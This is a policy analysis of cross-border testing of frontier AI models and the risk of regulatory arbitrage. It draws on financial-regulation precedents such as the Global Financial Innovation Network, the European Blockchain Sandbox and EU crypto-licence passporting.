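# Cross-border testing of AI models and regulatory arbitrage: what financial sandboxes and mutual recognition show

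## How a firm can choose its regulator, and what shared testing could change

In cross-border testing of AI models, authorities in two or more jurisdictions test the same model, at once or in sequence. Several governments run AI security or safety institutes, which evaluate the most capable systems, but no single body regulates AI for the whole world. Companies build a system in one country and deploy it in many, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that harm may occur outside the country where the system was built. Some officials and researchers therefore want states to share these tests or accept each other's results.

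A developer that faces many regulators may be able to choose among them. Shared testing could remove that choice or make it far more valuable. Much of the relevant theory comes from banking, where economists have studied the same problem for decades.

### Terms

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business or product so that it falls under lighter rules, without changing what it does. A bank does this when it books the same loans through a subsidiary in a country with lower capital requirements. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers with merchants who landed their cargo just outside a king's territory to avoid his tax.

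Forum shopping is the form of regulatory arbitrage in which a firm chooses which authority will judge it. A developer does this when it compares national regulators and takes its model to the one it expects to be friendliest.

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. In the UK's Digital Securities Sandbox, for example, firms try out new technology for trading and settling securities under the supervision of the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England. Firms can also shop around for a favourable sandbox. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that AI companies will exploit differences between the national sandboxes that the EU now requires.

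Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's test, certificate or licence without repeating the assessment. American and European drug regulators, for example, accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. Passporting is the EU rule that lets a firm licensed in one member state serve customers in all of them, so a financial firm with a Maltese licence can take on German clients. The state that licenses or first tests a product is its home state, and a state where people then use it is a host state.

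Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. For example, an institute might check how much a new model would help someone plan a cyberattack. Testing usually covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compiled evaluation research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

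### What "sharing a test" can mean

People who call for shared testing may mean any of four things. Suppose British evaluators find that a new model can guide a novice through a cyberattack. They could tell their Japanese colleagues, which is information sharing. The two teams could instead have run the test together, though they might still have disagreed about what the result meant. Japan could accept the British finding and skip its own test. Or a Japanese authority could permit the developer to sell the model, a legal decision that may depend on much more than one test. An evaluation institute can run tests and exchange findings for years without any power to grant or refuse that permission.

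Medical regulators have long distinguished reliance from recognition. The World Health Organization's safety manual *Covid-19 vaccines* sets out a scale that runs from fully independent decisions to mutual recognition. Under reliance, which falls between the two, an authority gives significant weight to a foreign assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) recommends reliance because regulators are short of staff and money while devices grow more complex. Recognition goes further, and a glossary from the National Academies in the United States defines it as the routine acceptance of another authority's work and decisions.

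Even recognition can be narrow. RAPS's *WHO drafts recommendations for regulatory reliance* gives the example of the transatlantic agreement on medicines, which covers manufacturing practice. A factory that passes inspection on one side need not be inspected again by the other, but each side still decides which drugs its own patients may buy. The British sandbox for digital securities involves even less recognition. Plato-Shinar and Godwin, in *Regulatory Cooperation in AI Sandboxes*, describe how its two regulators consult early and notify each other of serious investigations, while each keeps its own powers and answers for its own decisions.

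### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that shared testing reduces forum shopping. A developer that fails a test in one state can apply in another as if for the first time, provided no one there knows about the failure. This becomes harder once testers exchange results. Evaluators who work together also tend to adopt the same methods and thresholds, so a developer gains less by moving. Marwala makes a version of this argument and calls on governments to adopt mutual recognition of core safety standards. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that a common baseline in the United States, the EU and one other large jurisdiction would do much to deter arbitrage, even without universal agreement.

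The rival hypothesis is that mutual recognition would encourage regulatory arbitrage. Without recognition, approval from a lenient regulator in a small country gives a developer access only to that country's market, but if every other state must accept the approval, it gives access to their markets too. Developers then have more reason to seek out that regulator, and its government has more reason to keep it lenient, since the country gains the developers' business while other countries carry much of the risk. Plato-Shinar and Godwin see a similar danger in sandboxes, where authorities may offer overly broad concessions to attract innovative firms.

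Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of cooperation in mind. The case for shared testing is based on information sharing and joint tests, while the case against it is based on the duty to accept a foreign result. A single treaty could include both, and its outcome would then depend on which has the larger effect. A small calculation gives a rough idea of how large each effect is.

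### Five states and one model

Suppose five states test a model independently, and each passes an unsafe model 10% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. The overall error rates depend on the rule for combining their verdicts.

Under an any-one-passes rule, approval by one authority lets a model into all five states. An unsafe model is kept out only if all five testers catch it, which happens 59% of the time (0.9^5), so it gets through about 41% of the time. A safe model almost always gets through, because all five testers would have to fail it by mistake to keep it out.

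Under an all-must-pass rule, a product goes ahead only if every authority approves it. An unsafe model now gets through only if all five authorities are wrong, and the chance of that is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. But all five also have to judge a safe model correctly, which happens only about 59% of the time (0.9^5), so about four in ten safe models never reach the public.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) gives a general theory of how organisations should combine the judgments of people who make mistakes. The testers in this example are equally prone to both kinds of error, so under the paper's condition the all-must-pass rule does better when the expected loss from unsafe models exceeds the expected gain from safe ones. If one model in ten is unsafe, the loss from releasing an unsafe model must be more than nine times the gain from releasing a safe one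 for that rule to do better.

Sah and Stiglitz also give the formula for committees in which k out of n members must approve. If three of the five states suffice, the unsafe model is approved 0.9% of the time and the safe one 99.1%. For most products, that is much better than requiring only one approval or all five. Unanimity is better than three out of five only if the harm from a wrong release is more than about 420 times the benefit of a right one, which is implausible for a payment app but less so for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties.

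This can happen even when every regulator is honest and careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse groups in which every member wants the common good and any one of them can act alone. The most optimistic member then decides for everybody, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is too optimistic. They also show that the most pessimistic member decides when any member can block action, and give the Security Council veto as an example. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that history does not clearly favour waiting for consensus, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this.

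The percentages depend on assumptions that real testers will not meet. One is that testers make independent errors, which is rarely true. Five institutes that use the same benchmark will miss the same dangers, and a developer can tune a model to a test that it knows all five will run. Suppose that half of the time a shared factor leads all five states to the same verdict, right or wrong, and that the rest of the time they judge independently. The unsafe model's chance of approval under the any-one-passes rule falls from 41% to 25%, because extra attempts now help the developer less. Under the all-must-pass rule it rises from one in 100,000 to one in 20, so requiring five approvals offers much less protection than it appears to.

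A lax tester has the opposite pattern of effects. An example would be one state that passes unsafe models half the time while the other four still pass them 10% of the time.

| Testers | Unsafe model released if any one passes it | Unsafe model released if all must pass it | Safe model released if all must pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent testers | 41% | 0.001% | 59% |
| Same verdict half of the time | 25% | 5% | 75% |
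| Always the same verdict | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| One lax tester, otherwise independent | 67% | 0.005% | 59% |

If the lax state passes everything, a rule that requires only one state's approval releases every unsafe model, however good the other four testers are. If all five states must approve a model, the other four still limit releases to one in 10,000 unsafe models.

Hidden failures matter most where a developer needs only one pass to release a model. If each tester has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and either doesn't know about earlier refusals or ignores them, the developer's chance of getting at least one pass is 19% after two testers, 27% after three and 41% after all five. If the first refusal binds every tester, the chance stays at 10%. If it only makes later testers more careful, halving their error rate to 5%, the chance after all five is 27%. Secrecy also makes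 a pass weaker evidence that a model is safe. When one model in ten is unsafe, about 1.2% of the models that pass a single test are unsafe. If developers can try all five testers in secret, the unsafe share of released models rises to 4.4%.

Publicizing verdicts also has drawbacks. Making the first refusal binding keeps out one safe model in ten. If testers copy the first verdict they hear, whether pass or fail, five tests provide no more information than one. Sah and Stiglitz assume that evaluators tell each other only whether they judge a project good or bad. States could do better than under any vote-counting rule if they shared the underlying evidence. Bostrom and colleagues describe sharing data and reasoning as a first line of defence, but warn that disagreement often remains.

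Publicizing rejections may also affect which certifier applicants choose. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, study markets in which certifiers keep rejections secret, as most academic journals do. In their model, forcing certifiers to disclose rejections helps sellers as a group but can leave buyers knowing less about quality. A likely reason is that sellers who fear a public rejection avoid the demanding certifier. An AI developer might also avoid a demanding institute if it can choose who tests its model.

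### The weakest link

The any-one-passes rule with a lax member is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's protection is only as good as that of the least strict or least able participant. The idea comes from the theory of public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. Textbooks usually treat the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered goods for which only the smallest contribution counts. His example was a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everybody, so the island's protection depends on min(g₁, …, gₙ), where each g is the height of one person's wall.

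Hirshleifer was optimistic about the weakest-link rule because it discourages free riding. Where contributions add up, each person can slack and rely on the others, but on the island a slacker drowns too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in the laboratory that free riding is lowest under this rule.

This reassuring result applies to AI testing only if states have similar stakes. An islander who minds floods less than the neighbours will build a lower wall, which limits everyone's protection. A state that profits from hosting developers and expects most of the harm to fall abroad is in a similar position.

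Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, found a gap in the island story. An islander can build a wall around all of his own land, including the inland side, and stay dry whatever his neighbour does. With two owners on a square island, separate protection takes five lengths of wall where a joint sea wall would take four, but independence may be worth the extra length. The parallel in AI is a host state that keeps its own test and its own right to refuse a model. This duplicates work, but the state no longer depends on the weakest regulator. Separate testing gives little protection against an open-weight model, however, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

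Hirshleifer's other case, the "best-shot" good, is relevant to the all-must-pass rule. Only the largest contribution to such a good counts, and free riding gets worse. If every state must approve a model, the strictest competent tester protects all the others, so each of them can save money by approving models with little or no testing and relying on that tester. A scheme that requires five tests might then get only one real test.

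### Races to the bottom and to the top

The analysis so far has held the testers' standards fixed, but regulators may change them in response to each other. In a race to the bottom, each regulator lowers its standards to attract or keep firms, and all end up with weaker rules than they would have agreed on together. *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001) derives this result for bank supervisors who care about their banks' profits as well as stability.

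A regulator's incentive to loosen its rules depends on whether those rules follow its firms abroad. *The Cross-border Effects of Bank Capital Regulation* (Bahaj and Malherbe, 2023) compares two regimes. In the first, a bank follows its home state's capital requirement wherever it lends. A regulator that cuts the requirement makes its own banks cheaper to run in every market, and they take business from foreign rivals. In the second, each state's requirement applies to all loans made on its territory, whoever makes them, so the motive to undercut for market share disappears. (Bankers call the second regime "reciprocity", though it is nearly the opposite of mutual recognition.) Bahaj and Malherbe still find distortions in the second regime, because countries compete for scarce bank capital, which can push requirements too high or too low.

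There are also limits to how far regulators will loosen their rules to attract firms. Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2024), in *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, model two regulators, one keener on growth than the other. If their priorities differ enough, the cautious one keeps its preferred rules and loses the banks that can move. If their priorities are close, both may loosen their rules to compete for those banks. Neither adopts the rules that banks would choose, because each regulator bears costs when banks fail. This restraint would be weaker for AI wherever a bad model does most of its damage outside the state that approved it.

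The argument for a race to the top rests on the value of a strict regulator's approval. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a trade-off for applicants, in which a tougher certifier is less likely to approve them but its approval persuades more users. Farhi and colleagues observe that sellers often try the toughest certifier first, then turn to less strict ones if rejected. Forum shopping can therefore lead firms to stricter certifiers, as long as customers know and care who did the certifying. Mutual recognition puts this incentive at risk. If every certificate has the same legal force, a developer gains from a stricter one only when buyers care who issued it.

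Large markets can also raise standards through what Bradford (2014) called the Brussels effect. Companies that want to sell in the EU adopt its strict rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than several. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* traces the effect to the size of the EU's consumer market and its reputation as a regulator. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) doubted that it would soon work for AI. They expected governments to guard their independence on AI and cooperate only selectively, and companies can also evade a rule or withdraw from the market.

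There is more theory than evidence for regulatory races in either direction. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. A race requires firms that move in response to regulation and governments that set rules to influence those moves, and they found the two together only rarely. This weakens the case for a general race to the bottom, but it is less reassuring about testing. Moving a factory is expensive, whereas a developer that needs a certificate from abroad may only have to give the tester access to its model.

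Morrison and White (2008), in *Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation*, find that a common standard does more good than harm when regulators are about equally able. When their abilities differ widely, the standard has to suit the weakest regulator, and in the basic version of the paper's model the world is better off if each regulator keeps its own.

### Questions to ask of any scheme

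A lenient tester can offer firms little beyond access to its own market unless other jurisdictions must accept its results. If all of them must, passing its test gives a firm access to every market, and the figures for the any-one-passes rule apply.

A tester may disclose a refusal to the public, to other testers or only to the applicant. Who is told determines whether a second application is a fresh start, and whether the second tester can learn from the first one's evidence or can only copy its verdict.

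A host state may have the legal right to refuse a product but lack the staff, time or access to the model needed to judge it. It may also be able to act only after the product is in use.

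## The Global Financial Innovation Network and the European Blockchain Sandbox

Financial regulators tried cross-border testing several years before governments set up institutes to test AI models. In 2019 a group of them, the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), invited firms to try out products in two or more jurisdictions. GFIN received 82 applications over two rounds, which led to two live tests. No regulator had to accept another's conclusions, so GFIN is a case of cross-border testing without mutual recognition. In the European Blockchain Sandbox, which ran from 2023 to 2026, companies discussed their products with regulators from several countries, without any testing.

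### From "global sandbox" to network

The idea came from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had opened a domestic regulatory sandbox in 2016. By early 2018 the FCA had helped 60 firms test products on real customers, but only in the UK. It had cooperation agreements with nine foreign jurisdictions but couldn't offer firms a joint test with any of them. In February 2018 it asked for views on a "global sandbox". In the full version, which the FCA called an ambitious goal, a firm would test and launch a product in several jurisdictions at once. As a first step, the FCA suggested a college of regulators, so that a firm already working with one of them could reach the others.

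The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for banks and other large financial firms, wanted more than that. In its *Reply form for the FCA Global Sandbox* (2017, a misprint for 2018), it asked for a single application that would give a firm access to many regulators. It thought common sandbox standards would be the most efficient solution, but that passporting would also help. Passporting would have been a form of mutual recognition, since a firm that one regulator admitted could have tested under all of them.

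The FCA and 11 other organisations announced the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN) in August 2018 (FCA, 2018). The founders included authorities from Singapore, Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Australia and two Canadian provinces. They dropped the word "sandbox" from the name because the network would do more than run tests and because some interested regulators had no sandbox (GFIN, 2019). They also kept the arrangement loose, ruling out harmonised standards and letting each member decide which activities to join, including the tests.

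In its reply to GFIN's 2018 consultation, the Global Financial Markets Association, the worldwide industry alliance to which AFME belongs, thought the network could also identify regulatory arbitrage in new technologies and recommend closer coordination. But the FCA's *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)* page lists three functions: sharing experience, joint work on compliance technology, and trials for firms.

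The early membership was also narrow. *Global Financial Innovation Network*, a commentary from the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor (CGAP), a founder of the network, noted that all the members at the first meeting came from common-law countries. India, Kenya and Mexico had not joined. A later membership list on the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) page *Global Financial Innovation Network* includes regulators from Kenya and Mexico but none from India. Mainland China appears only through a local authority with observer status.

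### The 2019 pilot

The National Law Review reported that GFIN launched formally in January 2019 with 29 organisations, 17 of which offered trials. Firms had one month to apply, and GFIN received 44 applications. Each regulator judged the applications it received by its domestic criteria. In April the regulators announced that they would continue with eight firms, and from May to October they tried to agree on joint test plans. None of the eight firms produced a plan that satisfied every jurisdiction involved, according to GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020), and the pilot ended without a test.

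One reason was that nobody had defined cross-border testing. The regulators had assumed the meaning was clear, and expected firms that wanted to try a single product in several markets, or whose business crossed borders by nature, such as sending money abroad. Some applicants fitted that description, but others wanted to repeat the same test in several countries and compare the results, or to start in one country and move on to the next. Another group mainly wanted a regulator to introduce them to its foreign colleagues to help them enter new markets, and these firms applied to far more regulators than GFIN had expected.

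Finding local partners was a bigger obstacle. Many applicants sold RegTech, software that helps companies comply with regulation. They had to partner with a licensed financial firm before they could enter a regulator's domestic sandbox, and several could not find one outside their home market. One of the eight chosen firms, Starling Trust, used AI to help banks manage risks from staff conduct. Snaith and Kay, of the non-profit Open Data Institute, interviewed Stephen Scott, one of Starling's founders. GFIN had matched the company with regulators in Australia, Britain, Dubai and Hong Kong, and an early question was whether it should work with a different firm in each market. Scott also said that banks move slowly when a new technology relies on sensitive internal data, and he thought they were right to.

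The paperwork made things worse, because firms had to apply to each regulator separately and filed four to six applications on average. The most that any firm submitted was 14 according to GFIN's 2020 report and 17 according to its 2022 report. The pilot also had 17 regulators, so the later figure may be the number of regulators reported by mistake, or one firm may have applied to all of them.

Separate applications also let firms tell regulators different things, so GFIN's members shared everything they received and checked it for contradictions. Such sharing should make forum shopping harder, because a firm can't safely describe its product one way in London and another in Singapore. GFIN did not report whether the checks found any conflicts.

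### The second round, 2020–21

Before it tried again, GFIN defined cross-border testing as an initiative to test innovative products, services or business models in more than one jurisdiction, and published a compendium of what each regulator supervised and required of firms. It also replaced the separate applications with a single online form and introduced a common template that let each firm write one test plan for all the regulators it worked with.

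It also gave every firm a lead regulator. The pilot already had a coordinating regulator, but now each firm had one authority as its contact point. This authority passed questions back and forth, arranged the work on the test plan and told the firm whether it could go ahead. Every authority still made its own assessment, but the firm did not have to deal with each one separately.

Applications opened on 28 October 2020 and closed on 31 December. Under GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a firm had to choose at least two jurisdictions and give a reason for each. There was no upper limit and no application fee, and some firms selected more than a dozen regulators. The regulators assessed applications from January to March 2021, agreed on test plans between April and July, and supervised live tests from July to December.

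| Stage | Pilot, 2019 | First cohort, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators taking part | 17 | 23 |
| Applications | 44 | 38 |
| Firms that went on to plan a test | 8 | 9 |
| Live tests | 0 | 2 |

The figures come from GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) and leave one firm unaccounted for. Nine firms planned tests and two held them, which leaves seven, but GFIN writes that the "remaining six" either withdrew or could not get the regulators to agree to their plans.

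Most firms got no further than the assessment stage, where the regulators' entry criteria differed widely. Some regulators admitted unlicensed firms to their sandboxes and others did not, so a start-up might qualify in one country but not in another. Finding partners was again a problem, and some firms had wrongly believed that the regulators would do this for them. The new definition was broad enough to cover most of what applicants had wanted in the pilot, but regulators in different jurisdictions still understood it differently. Some firms also applied with concepts that were too undeveloped to test.

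Regulators also struggled to predict how much work some products would take, because the products needed approvals that had no precedent in the country. Lead regulators had a heavy workload. They handled queries from firms and colleagues in many time zones, and later supported other regulators that lacked IT experts and data analysts. GFIN concluded that its members should have agreed beforehand on terms of engagement, staffing and confidentiality. Planning ran late without those agreements. The pandemic added to the delay, because regulators found complicated products harder to understand without meeting the firms in person.

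Confidentiality would probably be harder to protect in AI than in finance. A developer that lets several governments examine an unreleased model may have to disclose trade secrets and security weaknesses. If five institutes start negotiating terms only once the model is ready, they could easily miss its release date. GFIN's second round took 14 months from the opening of applications to the end of the tests, and frontier developers may release several models in that time.

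According to GFIN's reports, products went untested mostly because firms weren't ready, partners were missing or entry rules were incompatible. The reports describe no product that regulators turned away because it looked dangerous. The low number of tests is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to organise several regulators around one product, but little evidence of how well such a group would catch a harmful one.

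### The two live tests

Accountants and natural language processing researchers founded Bedrock AI, a Canadian company whose software read the documents companies publish for investors and flagged signs of misconduct or an approaching crisis. The Ontario Securities Commission led the test, and the securities regulators of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec took part. Provinces regulate securities in Canada, so GFIN could treat them as separate jurisdictions, but the company and all four regulators were in the same country.

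The test plan had not settled how the regulators would judge the software. After discussing this further, they concluded that the company should turn its product into a tool for supervisors. GFIN reported that the tool then did in seconds what would take an expert forensic analyst several hours, and that it found probable indicators of wrongdoing in sample documents. GFIN gave no figures for missed cases or false alarms, so an outsider can't tell how accurate the tool was. The Canadian regulators kept working with the company, which later won an Australian government grant and developed a version of the tool with Australia's securities regulator.

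In the other test, Business Reporting – Advisory Group (BR-AG), a Polish company, had a platform that turned reporting rules into shared data definitions and templates. It used the test to build a template for financial firms to report their sustainability risks, with separate versions for banks, investment firms and insurers. This test involved more jurisdictions than the first. The Bank of Lithuania led it, and the central banks of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates took part, as did the authorities of Bermuda, Abu Dhabi's financial centre and Kazakhstan's financial centre in Astana. GFIN described the results as promising but again published no measurements.

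No Polish authority was among the six. If a firm's home regulator was outside the testing scheme, GFIN's rules called for a letter of non-objection from it only if the product or the test was a regulated activity in the home country. The lead regulator could therefore come from a country with no other responsibility for the firm. This would be awkward for a product that could do serious harm, because the home regulator usually knows the firm best and has the most power over it.

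Neither product held customers' money or gave them advice, so regulators had little reason to refuse them. GFIN explained that most applications came from RegTech firms because many of the participating jurisdictions did not require them to have a licence, which made their tests easier to arrange. Tools for supervisors may also have avoided the partner problem, because the regulators could try them out themselves. A new kind of loan or investment would have been harder for regulators to accept, and none reached a live test.

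### What a pass was worth

GFIN only roughly resembled an all-must-pass rule. Its 2022 report states in one place that a firm had to meet the criteria of every jurisdiction it applied to, and in another that a firm went forward if it satisfied more than one regulator. The FAQs support the second version, since they told firms that some of their chosen regulators might accept them and others refuse, and that they could then plan a test with those that accepted. On that reading, a firm needed at least two acceptances to continue, and each regulator could keep a test out of its own territory but could not stop it elsewhere.

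How strict the regulators appear depends on which reading is correct. Suppose that each of the 38 firms applied to five regulators, which decided independently. If a firm needed all five acceptances, each regulator would have to accept about 75% of its applicants for nine firms to get through. If a firm needed at least two, the rate would be only about 19%. The real decisions were not independent, because an unprepared firm would fail almost everywhere. Even so, we can't tell from the total whether the regulators were strict or generous, and GFIN published no acceptance rates for individual regulators.

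On either reading, a pass was valid only in countries whose own regulators had granted it, which removed most of the reward for forum shopping. A lenient regulator could offer at most a trial in its own market, usually for six months, and according to the FAQs either side could end it at any time. Testing under several regulators might also give firms credibility, according to the FAQs, but that gives them a reason to seek out respected authorities, as in Lerner and Tirole's model of certifiers.

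The single form also limited what a firm could hide, because every regulator it had chosen saw the same description of the product and the lead regulator could follow the firm's dealings with all of them. It is less clear whether other regulators also received the firm's information. According to the FAQs, it would be shared with the chosen regulators, but according to the 2022 report, the form went to all participating regulators. Test results without personal or confidential data could be shared with the whole network.

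Rejection had few consequences. GFIN's 2022 report names the two firms that tested but none of those that were rejected, so investors and customers would not have learned of a refusal from it. Refusals were also not binding, and regulators offered some rejected firms other help, including places in their domestic sandboxes. That was reasonable when a firm had been rejected because it lacked a foreign partner, but the same reasoning would not apply to a developer whose AI model had failed a safety test. A scheme that copied GFIN would need a rule for distinguishing these cases.

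### Why firms chose the same five regulators

Applications clustered on a few financial centres. The British and Singaporean regulators were each named in about 30 of the 38 applications, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority in 26, Abu Dhabi's regulator in 20 and Dubai's in 18. On average, each application named more than three of these five regulators.

This might look like forum shopping, because all five places compete for financial business and some relax their rules for newcomers. GFIN's 2019 report describes a Dubai licence that lets firms test ideas without meeting all the regulatory requirements at first. A firm could have applied there to get an easy start.

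Other explanations fit the pattern better. London, Singapore and Hong Kong are large markets with well-known regulators, and firms that want foreign customers would apply there whether or not the rules were lenient. Forum shoppers normally look for one friendly authority whose approval they can use elsewhere, but these firms applied to several at once, and each authority could admit them only to its own market. A single form went to all the regulators without a fee, so a firm could add another by writing little more than a sentence of justification.

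But the evidence doesn't rule out forum shopping. To detect it, a researcher would need to know how often each regulator accepted firms that others had refused, and whether firms knew this when they applied. Of the five most popular regulators, only Abu Dhabi's took part in a live test, which is suggestive. The others may have been stricter or busier, or they may have attracted more of the products that needed a licence.

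### GFIN since 2022

GFIN appears to have held no cross-border tests since 2021. The FCA's page on the network describes the round that closed to applications at the end of 2020 and mentions no later one. Membership kept growing, from more than 80 organisations in April 2023 (Malta Financial Services Authority [MFSA], 2023) to more than 90 by January 2025 (Dubai Financial Services Authority [DFSA], 2025).

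Most of the later activity consisted of events and discussions. In 2023 the FCA brought together 13 firms and 15 regulators and other organisations for a "TechSprint", an event at which firms developed and presented possible tools for tackling greenwashing, or misleading claims about environmental benefits. The FCA hosted the work in its digital sandbox, and a panel of judges picked winners (FCA, 2023). The regulators did not assess any product for their own markets.

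AI then became one of the network's main subjects. When New Zealand's financial markets regulator joined, MPA's *FMA joins Global Innovation Network* named AI and tokenisation (representing assets as digital tokens) as GFIN's key topics. In 2024 the British and Dubai regulators held roundtables on AI that consumers deal with directly, such as automated investment advice, and published a report in January 2025. DFSA presented the report as a way to share knowledge, not as regulatory guidance. Participants proposed a formal AI working group, according to A&O Shearman's *Global Financial Innovation Network report on use*, and DFSA announced that the network would look into whether a global AI sandbox was feasible. Such a sandbox would revive the FCA's original idea and apply it to a new technology, but none seems to have opened.

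GFIN still existed in 2026. The FCA's page said that the authority led and chaired the network, and still listed cross-border tests among the network's services. The Guernsey Financial Services Commission's *Global Financial Innovation Network* page referred to new initiatives to come, but the only GFIN reports it mentioned were from 2019 and 2020. A network that mainly exchanges knowledge gives firms no opportunity for regulatory arbitrage, but it also doesn't check their products.

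### Advice without permission: the European Blockchain Sandbox

The European Commission started its own cross-border scheme in 2023, for companies and public bodies that use blockchain or similar technology. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so one application can easily involve users, data and legal duties in several countries. The Commission hired a consortium led by the law firm Bird & Bird and its consulting arm, OXYGY, to run the scheme. The scheme had 20 places a year.

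The first call attracted almost 90 applications in two months. Applicants had to be based in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), to have existed as a legal entity for at least six months, and to have a product with a validated proof of concept. According to the European Commission's *European Blockchain Sandbox Best practices report* (2024), the organisers scored eligible applications on the product's maturity (40%), the legal questions it raised (40%) and its relevance to EU policy (20%). They then aimed to give five places each to microenterprises, small companies, larger companies and public bodies. Blockchain specialists made the selection, supervised by three academics. Bird & Bird, which would later lead the discussions, had no access to the applications.

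These criteria avoided some of GFIN's difficulties. They excluded early concepts and favoured projects with interesting legal problems, whereas in GFIN products without a legal precedent had burdened the regulators. The organisers also matched each project with relevant authorities. GFIN had left that choice to the firms, some of which applied to a dozen regulators without knowing what each one supervised.

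More than 50 national and EU regulators joined the sandbox's first round, according to the European Commission's *European Blockchain Sandbox* (2025), and well over 80 joined the second. They included financial supervisors and data protection authorities, which might never have discussed the same product otherwise. Some participated very actively, while others mostly listened.

A company normally had two 90-minute online meetings with its regulators. At the first, it presented its product and answered questions, and the organisers could invite more authorities before the second. The European Commission's *European Blockchain Sandbox Best practices report 2nd Cohort* (2025) describes how, after feedback from the first round, regulators in some cases, especially in finance, also met without the company to compare first impressions. The organisers sent the resulting questions and initial findings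 to the company before the next meeting.

The discussions dealt with points of law. A recurring question was whether entries on a blockchain count as personal data under EU privacy law and, if they do, how a company can comply when anyone may take part in the network. The regulators in the second round confirmed the first round's findings and discussed possible safeguards in more detail. They also found that the answers to legal questions about electronic voting depended on each country's election law, and they compared experience in Estonia, Romania and Greece.

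The European Blockchain Sandbox did not give companies permission to do anything. The Commission stressed that participation did not imply approval or endorsement, that the law applied in full throughout, and that the scheme included no technical or operational tests. It also admitted that it had to keep explaining this, because people associate the word "sandbox" with trials and relaxed rules. Participants exchanged confidential documents on a secure site that did not allow downloads.

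After the meetings, Bird & Bird drafted lessons for the published report and left out any point about which a participant had reservations. This rule protects companies' secrets and lets regulators speak freely without having their tentative views published. But it also makes disagreements the least likely points to be published. If one country's regulator thought a product was lawful and another thought it was illegal, either could keep that out of the report, even though other companies and regulators would want to know.

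The European Blockchain Sandbox ended in February 2026 with the report on its third cohort. Leaders League's *Bird & Bird, OXYGY and the European Commission publish final Best Practice* (2026) puts the total at 60 projects over three years. That is many more than GFIN's two tests, but the European scheme required far less of its regulators, who gave each project a few hours of discussion and remained free to decide differently if the company later applied for a licence.

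The Commission described the separate AI sandboxes under the EU's AI Act as complementary, and it expected some companies to move on to a sandbox that runs real trials. By then, a company might have a good idea of which regulators were most receptive, which could help it forum shop, particularly in areas of finance where passporting applies. But the stricter regulators at the meetings would also know about the product, and would have had a chance to raise their doubts with the more receptive ones before any of them received an application.

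## European crypto licences that are valid in every member state

In GFIN's trials each regulator decided only for its own market. Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), by contrast, a licence from one national authority lets an exchange, broker or custodian serve customers in all 27 member states. The authorities must recognise each other's licences and apply the same rules, a combination that some writers recommend for AI. Even so, less than nine months after the licensing rules took effect, the head of the French markets regulator accused crypto platforms of forum shopping, that is, of searching Europe for the authority that would ask the least of them.

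### How the passport works

The EU adopted MiCA partly to prevent regulatory arbitrage. In the preamble, the European Union (2023) warned that the lack of a common framework would encourage arbitrage, distort competition and make it harder for firms to expand across borders. MiCA's licensing rules have applied since 30 December 2024.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU agency that coordinates national securities regulators, gives the conditions for a crypto licence in *Article 59 Authorisation*. A firm must have a registered office in a member state where it carries out at least some of its services. Its effective management must be in the EU, and at least one director must live there. The firm applies to the authority in the state where it is registered, so a company new to Europe can choose its supervisor by choosing where to register. Banks don't need a separate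 crypto licence and only have to notify their home authority, according to ESMA's *Article 60 Provision of crypto-asset services by certain financial entities*.

To use the passport, a licensed firm only has to tell its home authority which countries it wants to enter, what it will offer there and when it will start. Under the adopted EU text, the home authority then has ten working days to forward this information to the host states and to ESMA. The firm does not need the host authorities' approval.

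A host state can intervene later, but it must first notify the regulator that granted the licence. Suppose the French regulator suspects that an exchange with a Maltese licence is mishandling customers' money. ESMA's *Article 102 Precautionary measures* requires it to have "clear and demonstrable grounds" and to notify the Maltese authority and ESMA. Malta then has a chance to deal with the problem, with no deadline set in the article. If the irregularities persist and amount to a breach of MiCA, France can take measures to protect customers, which may include stopping the exchange from doing business in France. It must inform Malta and ESMA before it acts, and Malta can take any disagreement to ESMA.

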